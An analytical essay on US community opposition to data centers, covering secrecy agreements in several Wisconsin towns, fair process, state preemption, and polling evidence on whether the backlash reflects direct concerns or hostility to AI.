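Better compensation and quieter equipment address a data center's effects on its neighbors, but many opponents also object to how officials and developers reached the decision to build it. That objection can be sound even if every fear about water, noise or bills is mistaken.

### Fair outcomes and fair process

Suppose a village council negotiates with a company in secret for a year, changes the zoning to suit it, and only then tells residents. The data center turns out to be quiet, uses little water and lowers everyone's taxes. Residents who said it would drain the aquifer were wrong, but those who said they should have had a chance to influence the decision were still right. Another village might publish every document, hold a vote and still end up with a noisy site and a bad tax deal.

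Objections to a data center's effects and objections to how the decision was made call for different evidence and different remedies. Meter readings can settle a dispute about water use, while emails, agendas and dates can settle a dispute about secrecy. A sound wall reduces noise, but the remedy for an unfair process is to reopen the decision while officials can still refuse the project. They may then approve the same project, so a valid complaint about the process isn't enough to show that the town should reject the data center.

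Paul's (2026) essay *Data Centers in the Public Interest* treats a right to refuse a project as separate from a fair division of its benefits and burdens. For example, a town can receive a generous payment for a project it had no power to stop.

Some people surely complain about the process because they already dislike the project, and wouldn't have minded if officials had kept a popular factory secret. That is a reason to doubt their motives, but it doesn't change whether officials hid the project.

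### How companies keep a project secret

Developers often buy land and sign agreements through a shell company, a legal entity that has no other business and hides the real customer's name. They also use code names, such as "Project Nova" for a Microsoft site. They ask officials, and sometimes landowners, to keep projects secret by signing non-disclosure agreements (NDAs).

Wisconsin Watch's *At least four local governments in Wisconsin signed data center secrecy deals* (2026) describes one example in Beaver Dam, a city of 16,000. In December 2023 the city's development corporation signed an NDA with a company called Balloonist LLC that barred the corporation from revealing even "the existence of the project." In July 2024 the city council voted 12 to 0 for an agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC, and in November it created a special tax district to help fund the development.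 Neither meeting's agenda mentioned a data center.

The public learned of a "potential data center project" in February 2025, 14 months after the NDA. A news report identified Meta as the likely customer that April, and Meta confirmed it eight months later in a Facebook post saying it was honored to join the community. A resident replied, "We would have been honored to have the opportunity to decline this."

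Beaver Dam isn't unusual. Wisconsin Watch cites a count in which 25 of 31 Virginia projects had NDAs. It also cites a New Mexico county where staff negotiated over a $165 billion project while an NDA kept information from elected officials. An Indiana woman told The New Republic that people in her community first heard a Meta data center described as a "technology campus" and expected an office with software jobs.

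### Why developers want secrecy

Tricia Braun, who runs the Wisconsin Data Center Coalition, says companies don't want competitors to know where they are building or how fast. Many early proposals are also never built. Trent Campbell, who leads Beaver Dam's development corporation, said that for months after the NDA nobody knew whether the project would happen. If cities announced every inquiry, they would alarm people about projects that never happen.

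The journalist Jasmine Sun, who spent about ten days reporting in Wisconsin and Michigan, gave two more reasons for the secrecy in an interview, *Why does everyone hate data centers?* (Silver, 2026). Developers often consider several towns at once, and NDAs stop the towns from talking to each other. Farmers also ask for far more money once they know the buyer wants to build a data center.

Hiding plans from competitors needn't harm residents much, because a company can withhold its name and still publish the size of the site and its power and water needs. Keeping land cheap does harm them, because the company saves money by paying local farmers less. A developer can fairly worry that one owner in the middle of the site will hold out for an enormous price, but only until it has options on all the land. Secrecy also weakens a town's bargaining position by preventing it from comparing offers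 with other towns. An official who signs an NDA for these reasons is helping the company get a better deal from the official's own constituents.

Both sides accept some confidentiality, so the dispute is mainly about when it should end. Braun says the public should hear about a proposal once staff have checked zoning, power and water and it is ready for elected officials to consider. Prescott Balch, a retired technology executive who advises opponents around the state, wants disclosure well before that. Beaver Dam didn't meet even Braun's standard, because the council voted seven months before the announcement. Campbell says the city was as transparent as it could be. That may have been true of the development corporation under the NDA, but it had signed the agreement voluntarily.

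### Menomonie

Menomonie, in northwest Wisconsin, also signed an NDA with Balloonist in February 2024. State records date the company to January 2024 (Volume One, 2025), which can't be right if it signed with Beaver Dam in December 2023. Balloonist is a Delaware company, so January 2024 may only be when it registered in Wisconsin. A resident who looked up the company would have learned little about the customer.

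Two months after the NDA was signed, the city council unanimously defined "warehousing" in its land use ordinance to include data centers. In February 2025 a draft pre-development agreement with Balloonist came before the council. According to the local site Eye on Dunn, the packet published before the meeting omitted the text, which appeared only in a later revision. The city announced the $1.6 billion proposal in July 2025, 17 months after the NDA, and annexed and rezoned the land in August. A business owner who organized opponents told Wisconsin Public Radio that when a project is secret, "people kind of assume the worst."

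Some of what opponents assumed about water may have been wrong. The city said the site would use about 75,000 gallons a day, roughly half as much as Menomonie's largest water user. That figure doesn't show how much the site would use on the hottest day, but it isn't evidence that the town would run out of water.

In a September 2025 statement, Mayor Randy Knaack wrote that the city stood to gain significantly and that the public seemed to be asking "at what cost." Wisconsin Public Radio reported that on September 17 he had the city tell Balloonist that he wasn't interested in a tax district or a development agreement for now. In January 2026 the council reversed the warehousing definition and created a separate zoning district, so the project has to reapply. The council delayed a vote on the zoning rules in October 2026, according to Baxtel's *Balloonist*, an industry directory entry. The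 project has been neither approved nor abandoned.

### DeForest

DeForest, a village of 12,000 near Madison, had no NDA. Its staff began working with Quality Technology Services (QTS) in March 2025 on a $12 billion campus that required annexing 1,600 acres from a neighboring town. Wisconsin Watch's *DeForest staff emails* (2026) includes a March 17 message in which the village planner discussed how to win the annexation and other approvals without disclosing the project's details, which the planner admitted "will be difficult."

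The village announced the project in October. On November 18 the village president, Jane Cahill Wolfgram, said board members had "just learned about this project in the last couple of weeks." But one trustee wrote that board members had been offered meetings with the developer about ten weeks earlier, and Cahill Wolfgram later said she had met QTS on October 1. She also said she knew of nothing done behind the scenes.

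The village had negotiated a strong contract, which Kertscher (2026), in *Why Madison Suburb of DeForest Shot Down $12 Billion Data Center Project*, describes in detail:

- QTS would pay property tax on at least $1.2 billion for 15 years, worth an estimated $12 million a year to local governments and schools. If the site were worth less, only the village's own share was guaranteed.
- It would put $50 million into community projects and pay for the roads, pipes and power equipment that the site needed.
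- It would repair or replace any private well within a quarter mile that the project contaminated, and buy homes there that it seriously harmed for at least 110% of their assessed value.
- If the data center closed, the village could reclaim the land.

The buyout was less generous than it sounds, because assessments can lag behind market prices. Still, a researcher at the nonpartisan Wisconsin Policy Forum said other development agreements lacked such terms, and Shawn Haney, an opponent, thought the concept was good.

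Wisconsin Watch published its investigation of the secrecy on January 26, 2026. The next day the village said the project was not feasible (Wisconsin Watch, 2026), and it never held a vote. The timing suggests that the secrecy mattered, but the annexation needed a supermajority, and a resident who opposed it thought the board had never had the votes. A state agency had also advised that the annexation was against the public interest because of doubts about water and sewer service.

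### Caledonia

Microsoft didn't use an NDA in Caledonia, a village of 25,000 on Lake Michigan. Residents found out about Project Nova in the summer of 2025, when a neighbor noticed a rezoning sign in a 244-acre field, according to Lapowsky's *The new rules for killing a data center*. Microsoft identified itself as the company behind the project in late September, less than a week before the planning commission's vote.

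Balch, who lives about a mile and a half away, organized residents to win over a majority of the seven-member village board. He argued mostly about lost open space and the risk of relying on one taxpayer. Nancy Pierce, a trustee, cared more about the secrecy, and thought it was almost too late to build trust by the time Microsoft came forward. She asked what construction drilling would do to the aquifers, and Microsoft had no answer. Much of the engineering is normally done after rezoning, so residents have the most power over a project when they know the least about it.

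The planning commission approved the rezoning. Microsoft withdrew on October 10, days before the board was due to consider the rezoning, saying it had listened to the community. Balch believed three trustees were on his side, one short of a majority, so the outcome of a vote was uncertain. He has since won a seat on the board, and Microsoft has given up NDAs with local governments.

### What a ban on NDAs would change

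None of the three projects has gone ahead as proposed, but that is weak evidence that secrecy causes projects to fail. Wisconsin Watch counted seven very large projects in January 2026. One of the four with NDAs, Beaver Dam's, was under construction, compared with two of the three without. Seven cases are too few to show much.

Clint Moses, a Republican state representative from Menomonie, has proposed banning data center NDAs in Wisconsin, and legislators in Florida, Michigan and New Jersey have considered similar bans. A ban might have helped Menomonie but would have changed nothing in DeForest or Caledonia, where officials or the company kept quiet without an NDA. Requiring towns to publish a project's size, power and water needs before their first official vote would cover more cases.

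### Decisions over residents' heads

Disclosure is of limited use to residents who have no way to refuse a data center. A 2025 West Virginia law reduces local governments' power to zone and regulate data centers, according to Mural (2026), in *Harvard scholar*. New Hampshire legislators defeated a similar bill in May 2026. State officials can also pressure local governments without a new law. Hood County, Texas, rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator asked the attorney general to intervene.

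Developers also go to court. Saline Township, Michigan, voted down a $16 billion data center planned for Oracle and OpenAI, and the developer sued to overturn the decision. The township settled, and construction began within weeks of the vote, according to the headline of *A Michigan farm town voted down plans* (Goldman, 2026). Other Michigan officials now say they are powerless to stop data centers, and residents who tried to recall officials have struggled to get onto the ballot (Figueroa Nogueira, 2026, *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights*).

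The threat of a lawsuit can also silence officials. In Wisconsin Rapids, where a developer wants to turn a closed paper mill into a data center, organizers told Hard Reset (*Communities are aligning to fight data centers*, 2026) that no city official would oppose the project publicly. They believe officials fear that the developer would use public opposition in court as proof of bias.

Developers also have a claim to fair process. The company suing Chatham County, North Carolina, says it spent millions after the county confirmed that the zoning allowed its project. When a county changes its rules after a company has relied on them, the company has a complaint similar to the residents'.

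In Utah, officials approved a giant data center over local opposition. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?* quotes a USA Today columnist who wrote that the center would use more than twice the energy of the whole state. New Lines Magazine's *The AI boom sparks a rural rebellion in Utah* reports from Box Elder County, which supplies most of the Great Salt Lake's water.

In November 2026, weeks after voters approved local restrictions across the country, the Senate passed a bill that would make data centers easier to build, according to NPR's *The case for data centers* (2026).

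### The case for state control

A town's refusal of a data center affects people outside the town. CROWE (2026), an economic research center at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, found that the state's manufacturers had reported at least $1.6 billion in orders and backlog related to data centers. Workers at those factories can't vote in DeForest. However, the manufacturers supply projects across the country, so they may keep much of that business if a campus moves to another state. The potential harm to these workers is therefore a stronger argument against refusals everywhere than against one town's refusal.

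Wisconsin regulators expect peak electricity demand to rise from 14.2 gigawatts in 2026 to more than 20 by 2032, with three data centers causing about 72% of the increase, or roughly 4 gigawatts. Approving one of these sites can also raise bills for people in other towns who had no say, so the same reasoning would let a state block a project that a town wants.

Another argument is that public hearings favor people with free time and strong feelings. Holly McManus, a Caledonia trustee, heard from residents who wanted Microsoft's investment but were afraid to say so. At a planning meeting in Wisconsin Rapids, nobody spoke in favor. By the organizers' own account, the agenda allowed only discussion, but the crowd booed until the commission voted to explore a moratorium. Opponents who want officials to follow proper procedure should object to that vote too.

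Hearings may misrepresent a town, but polls and ballots suggest that they correctly show whether most residents support or oppose data centers. If the concern is that supporters stay silent, a referendum lets them vote, while state officials who override a town can only guess what they want. The effect on the regional power grid is a better reason for state control. A state board can also give residents a fair process without giving each town a veto, if it publishes the contracts, holds hearings near the site and explains its decision.

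### What Sun heard in Wisconsin and Michigan

The activists Sun met were angrier at their own councils and mayors than at AI or the companies behind it. They accused these officials of selling out to a corporation that arrived with "a check and an NDA." Few brought up AI unless she asked.

*No data centers in my backyard* (Sun, 2026) attributes the fights to the physical effects of the sites, a failed process, weak benefits, and low trust in companies and government. People answered claims about closed-loop cooling, taxes and jobs with "I don't believe them." Larger offers sometimes made people more suspicious because the offers looked like bribes. Sun argues that a backroom deal insults residents by implying that their agreement never mattered, even when the deal would leave them better off.

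Supporters of data centers told Sun that they regretted the NDAs. Officials who had signed them couldn't correct rumors about water or the deal that spread on Facebook. Some of the distrust is also justified. In 2017, Wisconsin officials signed a huge development deal with the manufacturer Foxconn for Mount Pleasant, and it largely fell through.

Sun's interviews are good evidence of how people in these disputes explain themselves, but she went to towns with active fights, so the interviews can't show how common each reason is. An accusation of corruption may also sound more respectable than a complaint about the view. Many people she met suspected their opponents of taking money, but an NDA shows only that officials kept a secret, not that anyone paid them. An organizer in Wisconsin Rapids gave some support to Sun's account, saying she knew people who had no objection to AI or data centers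 but opposed the project because of how the city had handled it.

### Whether openness or binding promises win support

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether earlier disclosure makes people more willing to accept a data center. Pollsters have asked about payments and guarantees (see the previous section), but usually without specifying when residents learned of the project or who would enforce the promises.

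Enforcement is a serious concern in Wisconsin Rapids, where the city has proposed a community benefit agreement, a contract that sets out what a developer owes the town. Residents doubt that it would bind a tenant who leases the site later. One organizer said a billionaire owner would just pay a $10,000 fine every day. That would come to $3.65 million a year, about 0.4% of the cost of a $1 billion data center, so the fine might well be cheaper than compliance. Another organizer lives near a dog food plant that has paid the city fines for its smell for years, and the smell continues.

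A contract can deal with much of this by binding later owners and tenants, requiring a deposit that the town keeps if the company breaks its promises, and providing compensation for people who are harmed. DeForest's agreement included well repairs and home buyouts, though neighbors might still have needed the village to enforce them. Anna Haensch, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor, is working with colleagues on a framework that towns could use to negotiate such terms.

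DeForest is the closest thing to a test of a strong binding agreement, and the agreement didn't save the project. But the village announced the agreement in January 2026, more than two months after the project became public, and by then opponents had already organized. The same offer might have fared better if residents had helped write it, or had at least seen it in October.

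## Whether the objections are about data centers or about AI

Many commentators think the backlash is really about AI and that opponents with nothing against AI, like some of those in Wisconsin Rapids, are exceptions. Others take the complaints about water, noise and bills at face value. Which view is right affects what a developer or a council can do, because quieter fans won't win over people who want to stop AI, nor will an AI safety law win over people kept awake by the noise.

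On the direct-concern account, people oppose data centers because of the effects they expect, whether or not they are right to expect them. On the proxy account, water and noise stand in for hostility to something else, usually AI, job losses or the power of technology companies. The two accounts predict different things:

| | Direct concern | Proxy for AI |
|---|---|---|
| How opposition changes | With beliefs about data centers | With hostility to AI, or with how much people think about AI |
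| Who objects | People who like AI object about as much as others | People who like AI object much less |
| The same building with a use unrelated to AI | Almost as unpopular | Much less unpopular |
| AI safety rules attached to the project | Little effect | Opposition falls |

The reasons people give are missing from the table because they separate the accounts poorly. Both accounts expect people to complain about water.

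### Masley's case for direct concern

Masley, the blogger who questioned the water figures for ChatGPT and for Google's project in Chile, makes the fullest argument that people object to data centers themselves. Masley worries about advanced AI and would find it more satisfying if the public shared that worry. But Masley also spends a lot of time rebutting claims about data centers, and admits that a backlash based on mistaken facts would be convenient.

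Opposition to data centers does not seem to be a way of punishing technology companies, because the companies are popular and fewer people dislike them than dislike the buildings. Only 5% of Americans strongly disapprove of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. The figure for Meta is higher, at 22%, but people who like Facebook still outnumber those who dislike it by 13 points.

Amazon's warehouses are among the best-liked buildings in the polling Masley cites, even though blocking a warehouse would do more to limit the company's power over a town than blocking a data center.

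The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI has stayed about the same since roughly the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Opposition to data centers, by contrast, jumped within a year.

Finally, most opponents don't mention AI when pollsters ask them for their reasons.

The first two steps are good evidence against a grudge toward particular companies but weaker evidence against a more general worry about the industry, since a person can like Amazon's deliveries and still think that technology companies have too much power. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), 52% of voters named Big Tech as the greater threat to the country's future and 47% named big government, compared with 35% for technology companies and 58% for the government in 2019. Masley's reply to polls like this, that people dislike anything with "big" in front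 of it, doesn't work here because both choices had "big" in front of them.

The warehouse comparison is also weak evidence about attitudes to AI, because warehouses don't make people think of AI. But Masley mentions that a chip factory draws 11 points more opposition than an ordinary factory, and that an "AI data center" is less popular than a traditional one. Masley suggests that people may dislike AI, or may correctly assume that AI data centers are much larger.

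### The reasons people give

In April 2026 Gallup asked Americans to explain in their own words why they favored or opposed a local data center. Half of the opponents mentioned its use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy, as Jones reports. Opponents also mentioned quality of life (22%), the cost of living (20%), pollution (16%) and a negative view of AI (14%), according to the Washington Times (2026). The shares add up to more than 100% because people could give several reasons.

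Masley adds a category of specific AI concerns, such as misuse and privacy, which 13% of opponents mentioned. Depending on how much the two AI categories overlap, between 14% and 27% of opponents mentioned AI, so Masley concludes that about three-quarters did not. But Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them* lists a third category, with 12% worried about jobs or about AI replacing workers. Including it raises the upper limit to 39%, and the writer Zac Hill puts the maximum at 41%. So a majority of opponents, around 60% or more, still didn't mention AI. They had probably not forgotten the connection, because Gallup's question about local data centers described the centers as supporting AI.

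In a July Fox News poll, opponents of data centers outnumbered supporters by 40 points and, when asked for their primary reason, cited energy use, water use and pollution (Balara, 2026, *Cool your servers! Voters reject data centers*). Asking for the primary reason is a poor way to measure AI's influence, because it misses voters for whom AI is a secondary reason.

A question that lists possible reasons has the opposite fault, because most people will agree that a factor mattered a little if a pollster suggests it. In its June 2026 survey, the University of Virginia asked how much each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced people's judgment. Close to 80% of opponents said that all five had. When the university asked for reasons without a list in the same survey, the most common words in the answers were "water," "resources" and "environment." The 80% figure is therefore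 far too high an estimate of how many opponents care much about AI.

Two other studies are often cited as evidence for direct concern, but both are weaker evidence than they seem. *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans* (Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, 2026) found that 45% of 2,187 respondents were most worried about electricity and 27% about water, but the question was about their biggest environmental concern, so nobody could answer "AI." *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) used a language model to sort 798 Reddit posts by their position on data centers. Opposing posts fell into four groups: resource use (43%), secrecy and disputed approvals (34%), political calls for a pause (13%) and corporate accountability (8%). No group was about AI. But the model was instructed to count any post that raised concerns about water, electricity, costs or health as opposed, so the opposing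 posts were bound to include many of these. The political group is also hard to classify because it consists largely of posts about Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to halt construction so that democracy can catch up with AI.

### Can people report their own motives?

*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is the most forceful reply to arguments like Masley's. It argues that data centers combine six things people dislike or distrust: AI, big technology companies, other people holding their data, big money, new construction, and projects that create few jobs. The essay says that people "latch onto" water and noise afterward, and that a breakdown of the reasons they give is worth little because they don't know why they are opposed.

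Gallup's data provide some support for this. Among Americans who don't worry about the quality of the environment, 52% still oppose a local data center, as do 65% of those who don't worry about the availability and cost of energy. So the two most common kinds of objection can't fully explain the opposition, although someone with no general worry about the environment may still object to a noisy building next door.

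But the essay's claim is too strong if it means that people made up their reasons after turning against data centers. Change Research asked voters an open-ended question in March 2025, when 51% still supported a local data center. Energy demand already came up in nearly a third of the substantive answers, and people also worried about grid strain and water use. These concerns were common a year before most people were opposed, but people gave them less weight then.

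People also have less reason to hide their views in an online survey than at a hearing. A speaker who wants to win at a zoning hearing will talk about traffic and wells, because officials can act on those and can't regulate AI. Someone answering Gallup online gains nothing by leaving AI out. Still, stated reasons are unreliable evidence for either account, since people who say they oppose AI could be wrong about their motives too.

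### Flat views of AI, rising opposition

The best evidence on change over time is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). Opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which is within the margin of error, and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at 68%.

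This fits Masley's third step well, and it rules out the simplest proxy explanation, that people came to oppose data centers because they had turned against AI. Seb Wride of Public First said in August that the rise in opposition reflected "growing concern about AI in general," but the Annenberg survey found no such growth.

However, a stable attitude toward AI can still increase opposition to data centers if people begin to connect the two. Suppose 39% of adults dislike AI in both spring and summer, but in the spring many of them haven't connected it with local data centers. If 55% of those who dislike AI and 45% of everyone else oppose a local data center in the spring, overall opposition is 49%. By the summer, those who dislike AI have made the connection, and 86% of them are opposed. Everyone else's views are unchanged, so overall opposition rises to 61%. Both totals match Annenberg's.

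Annenberg's results by AI use allow a rough test of whether dislike of AI drove the rise. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. If dislike of AI drove the rise as in the example, about 67% of nonusers and 57% of heavy users should oppose a local data center. The actual figures were 64% and 60%, a gap of 4 points instead of 10, which favors direct concern about data centers. But the survey had only about 280 nonusers and 450 heavy users, so the margin of error on the gap is around 9 points, too large to rule out dislike of AI as the cause.

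Fox News's June poll had very different results, with 54% of people who use AI at least weekly favoring a local data center, compared with 32% of all voters. Based on the poll's other figures on AI use, support must have been at least 27 points higher among weekly users than among everyone else. Among voters who described AI as innovative or helpful, 68% were in favor. Annenberg offered a neutral option and Fox didn't, but that probably can't explain so large a difference. The polls also differ on age. Annenberg found the most opposition among adults under 30, while Fox found less among the young than among people over 65. Neither poll's subgroup results should carry much weight until these differences are explained.

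Annenberg's totals give a firmer result because they don't depend on people's accounts of their own motives. If 61% oppose a local data center and 39% expect AI to harm the country, at least 22% of adults oppose one without expecting that harm, which is more than a third of all opponents. Some of these people may still have particular fears about AI, since many more Americans expect it to hurt jobs and privacy than to improve them.

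Two other trends complicate the claim that views of AI have stayed flat. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that the share who were extremely or very concerned about that impact rose from 41% to 53% in a year, with Democrats accounting for much of the increase. That view of AI did change, but it concerns AI's physical effects, so it fits the direct-concern account at least as well. Blue Rose Research found in March 2026 that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue it tracked, though it still ranked 30th of 40. This rise is compatible with flat views, because people can care more about AI without changing their opinion of it.

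The proxy account explains one fact better than Masley does. According to Change Research, opposition to building data centers anywhere in the country rose by 39 points between March 2025 and April 2026, the same as opposition to building them locally. A data center's noise and its effects on wells don't reach people in other states. Some of the national opposition may come from concern about electricity bills, the climate or other towns, but if the grievances were purely local, opposition should have risen less nationally.

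### Data centers compared with other buildings

Comparing data centers with buildings that impose similar burdens is another way to find out what people dislike. In the ITIF and Public First poll, a data center ranked last of ten local developments and drew much more opposition than other large buildings.

| Build this in your community? | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 44% | 23% |
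| Shopping mall | 42% | 26% |
| Office complex | 35% | 25% |
| Power plant or electric infrastructure | 35% | 33% |
| New data center | 26% | 46% |

Other polls show the same pattern. The Washington Examiner reports that Heatmap's polling found Americans were more likely to support a coal power plant near them than an AI data center. A coal plant does much more harm to its neighbors' health, and the LessWrong essay concludes that the opposition can't be mainly about physical effects.

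That conclusion assumes people know that a coal plant is much more harmful than a data center. If they believe a data center will drain the town's water and double their bills, they may sincerely rank it below a coal plant. The direct-concern account only requires that people expect bad effects. The essay also says that transmission lines poll about as badly as coal plants, although they do almost no harm. If so, many people oppose large new infrastructure of any kind, which would explain part of the hostility to data centers without any reference to AI.

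In the University of Virginia's randomized experiment, each participant judged a data center, a warehouse, a nuclear plant or a landfill. The UVA National Security Institute concludes that participants judged warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills on their pros and cons, but that those judging data centers were "passing judgment on the AI industry at large."

Randomization made the four groups alike on average, so the differences between their answers come from the facilities. But the experiment doesn't show which feature of a data center caused them. A data center differs from a warehouse in its water use, power demand, number of employees and amount of bad press, as well as in its connection with AI. People's low expectations of what the town would gain could be a judgment on the AI industry or an accurate judgment about a building with 50 permanent staff.

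The Salata Institute at Harvard reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar comparison. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025, support for a data center averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support). An e-commerce warehouse scored 0.61, a car factory 0.57 and a petrochemical plant 0.37. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, said people judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects, "as a mix of benefits and burdens."

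Timing could explain the disagreement. Most of the swing against data centers came after November 2025. That month, nearly two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to bring long-term jobs, and data centers ranked comfortably ahead of petrochemical plants. Data centers were already linked to AI then, so that link alone didn't put them at the bottom of the ranking.

Ansolabehere also found that expected quality of life was nearly three times as closely linked to support as electricity prices, pollution, jobs or growth. But "it would make life here worse" is close to another way of saying "I'm against it," so the link would be strong whatever the reason for the opposition.

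### The same building with a different purpose

The most direct test is to compare support for data centers with different uses. ITIF and Public First asked people whether they wanted more of several kinds of facility in America. 42% supported more data centers for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, and 24% were opposed. For data centers that train AI models, 31% were in support and 33% were opposed. Net support (supporters minus opponents) was 20 points lower for AI training. The gap was 26 points among people intending to vote Democratic and 13 among those intending to vote Republican.

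This is good evidence that AI matters, though the size of the effect is uncertain because a respondent who hears "training AI models" may picture a much bigger building that uses more water. Another question in the poll, about office space for a new AI laboratory, avoids this problem because such an office needs no cooling towers. Support was 34% and opposition 29%, a net of 5 points. An ordinary office complex had net support of 10 points, even though that question was about the respondent's own community, where people usually support new projects less. So net support for an office is at least a few points lower when it is for AI.

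Location seems to matter about as much as purpose. A data center with no stated purpose in the respondent's own community had a net of −20. If the same data center "in America" would fall between the banking and AI versions, moving it into the community lowers the net by 18 to 38 points.

In the Change Research wording experiment, mentioning AI made little difference, most likely because by April 2026 people already assumed that data centers were for AI. Saying that a data center is for banking does give them new information. The experiment therefore shows that the phrase "AI data center" isn't what turns people against a local project, but it doesn't show that AI is unimportant.

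In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, tested the prediction about safety rules. Its *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports that 57% of likely voters would keep out a data center with no AI-specific rules. With safety guardrails attached, 38% would keep it out and 47% would allow it. The direct-concern account doesn't easily explain this drop, because rules about AI models don't protect a town's water.

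But the poll didn't compare AI rules with another kind of safeguard, such as noise limits. Another poll found that commitments to cover electricity costs also soften opposition, so part of the 19-point drop may come from people liking any rules at all. Some respondents could also have taken "safety guardrails" to mean rules about the building.

### A fight about AI or a way to fight AI

Several essays treat data centers as a proxy for AI without distinguishing residents' motives from activists' strategy. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) calls the buildings "the proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself." It cites the number of blocked projects, warnings from two senators, AI investors' spending on elections, and headlines from Reuters and Vox. This evidence shows that national politicians and journalists connect the fights with AI, but not what residents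 of DeForest thought.

Astra Taylor and Saul Levin, quoted in The Week, argue that a local fight over land use can double as opposition to AI, because people who can't stop a company from distributing its model can still speak at a city council meeting. The LessWrong essay adds that a data center is prominent in a way AI itself isn't, because it is a physical thing that people can act against.

The essay also borrows Hill's comparison with a 1965 proposal for a National Data Center. The privacy scholar Arthur Miller called such plans a "lightning rod" for vague discontent with the computer revolution. Hill concludes that today's fight is "at best tangentially about AI." The parallel is imperfect because the 1965 center would have pooled government records, so people who feared for their privacy were objecting to what it would do.

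Other critics of the AI companies doubt that data centers are a good target. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues that blocking them is a tempting shortcut that won't give the public control over how AI develops. Schneier (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, sees the campaigns as a starting point and thinks the companies would rather argue about the pace of construction than about whether AI should replace teachers and doctors. Both essays try to steer the opposition toward AI policy, which suggests much of it isn't about AI policy yet. Jasmine Sun's interviews in Wisconsin and Michigan also suggest this.

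### Mixed accounts that fit the evidence

Perhaps AI matters mainly because it makes a data center's benefits look small. A family living near a hospital may put up with helicopter noise at night, but would sincerely complain about the same noise if the flights served a casino. Similarly, people who see little value in AI have little reason to accept a data center's water use or hum, and they name these when a pollster asks why they object.

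This account explains why most opponents don't mention AI and why changing the building's purpose still changes their answers. It also fits the low expected benefits in the University of Virginia's experiment. Third Way's *What's in It for Me?* finds that support depends on whether communities gain substantially without bearing the costs, and that people don't trust companies or government to protect their interests. Ben Green of the University of Michigan similarly blames both anxiety about AI and resentment that billionaires gain while the host town gets almost nothing (Hindi 2026, *Green*). Even Masley thinks people may be more willing to criticize data centers because they don't feel they benefit from what happens inside.

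The small benefit people expect from AI explains why opposition is high better than why it rose. The share of Americans expecting AI to be good for the country was 18% in the summer of 2026, unchanged from the spring. Something else must have changed, probably the drawbacks people expected and how much attention they paid to them. Masley cites years of news stories about water and power, followed by a building boom that brought proposals to many more towns. The LessWrong essay cites bandwagon effects, in which people feel freer to object once others do. Both could be right, and the polls don't show which mattered more.

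Opponents probably also differ in their motives. According to Gallup, between 14% and 39% of opponents mention AI, and in the AI Policy Institute's poll, a third of opponents dropped their opposition when the project came with AI rules. These figures measure different things, and the second may be inflated, but both suggest that AI is a main reason for a sizable minority. That minority probably includes more Democrats than Republicans, and this motive may be more common among national campaigners than among people who live beside a site.

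The evidence is hard to reconcile with either the theory that most opponents talk about water as a cover for fear of AI or the idea that AI barely matters. Masley concludes that AI is a meaningful factor for a minority, which is probably about right for conscious motives. But this likely understates how many people would accept the same building if they valued its purpose.

A better experiment could measure this. Researchers would describe the same campus to respondents, keeping its size, water use, noise and tax payments fixed, and randomly vary only the tenant, for example an AI company, a bank or a hospital network. Other respondents would read about the AI company's campus with half the water use and noise. If changing the tenant shifted opinion more than halving the burdens did, the proxy account would be much better supported. No published poll seems to have tested both changes.

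## What rebuttals change, and why objections persist

Whatever turns people against a data center, companies and their defenders usually respond by correcting the facts. Late in 2025, Meta spent more than $6 million on advertisements praising data centers in eight states and Washington, D.C., Fortune reported. In August 2026, the Georgia Chamber of Commerce started a campaign to defend data centers against worries about water and energy (Tagami, 2026, *Georgia Chamber to counter ‘misinformation, disinformation’ about data centers*). Opposition in Heatmap's polls rose from 42% in August 2025 to 75% in August 2026, though it might have risen even faster without the advertising.

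A correction can lead someone to drop a false belief, drop their opposition to a data center, or stop repeating the claim, but these don't always happen together. The journalist Karen Hao withdrew the claim that a Google data center in Chile could need a thousand times as much water as the local population, but still argued that it could need more than the entire population. Masley withdrew a poll result that seemed to show that facts about water win people over, but kept the conclusion it had supported. Both could reasonably do this because neither argument depended on a single number.

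### Survey tests of information about data centers

Some commentators think people object to data centers' water use because nobody has put the numbers in context. *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?* (Clark and Halsey, 2026), a paper by two Caltech researchers, tested this in December 2025 on 2,247 registered voters. Everyone read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water in July 2022 and an estimated 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A random third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would run 100,000 homes or a new aluminum smelter. More than 60% opposed a hyperscale data center in their area, and the comparisons made little difference.

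Clark and Halsey's result is weaker evidence against rebuttals than it looks. Seventeen Olympic pools may sound like a lot of water, and 100,000 homes certainly sounds like a lot of electricity. With about 750 people in each group, the survey could also have missed an effect of up to about 5 points. They didn't correct a false statement or ask what people believed, so their result covers only opposition.

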